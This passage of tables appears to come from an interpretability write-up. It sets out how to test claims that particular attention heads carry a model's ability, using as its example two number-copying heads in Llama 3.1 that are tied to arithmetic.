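| The unedited model uses the site | Show that the site carries the information on ordinary inputs; replace it with values from other inputs and watch for backup components; check the size of the effect against copying the whole state; keep later components within their usual range | The effect depends on activity that ordinary inputs never produce, or replacing the site's value does no harm even with backup components held at their normal outputs |
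| The site serves the whole capability | Vary content, wording and format; test unrelated tasks, and simpler tasks that share a step with the skill | Some forms of the skill survive intact, or the damage follows a shared step or answer format instead of the skill |
| The same holds in other models | Repeat the tests in separately trained models, matching components by what they do | A model with the same capability does not depend on matching components |

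Someone who says that a few heads carry mathematical ability is making a claim about a whole capability. For the two main heads in Llama 3.1, which copy the numbers in a sum to the position where the model answers, the table gives these results:

| Claim about the two heads | What could still refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Removing them lowers mathematics scores | No drop on newly written problems | Strong: the drop is large, and removing random heads has much less effect |
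| They control which numbers the model adds | Copying the first number's head from "50 + 36 =" into "41 + 27 =" does not produce 77 | Incomplete: patching them has large effects, but nobody has reported this test |
| The unedited model uses them in sums | Giving them values from other sums leaves the answers correct, even with backup heads held at their normal outputs | Good for short sums |
| They serve mathematics as a whole | Algebra or geometry survives their removal, or the model also becomes unable to repeat a number | Weak: the model still solves many word problems without them |
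| Other models depend on similar heads | A model that is good at arithmetic has no heads that fetch numbers, or does not need them | Mixed: several models have such heads, but the heads behind the largest drop, in Qwen2.5 7B, may do something else |

The test with 77 would be easy to run and unusually informative, because 77 is not the answer to either sum (68 and 86).
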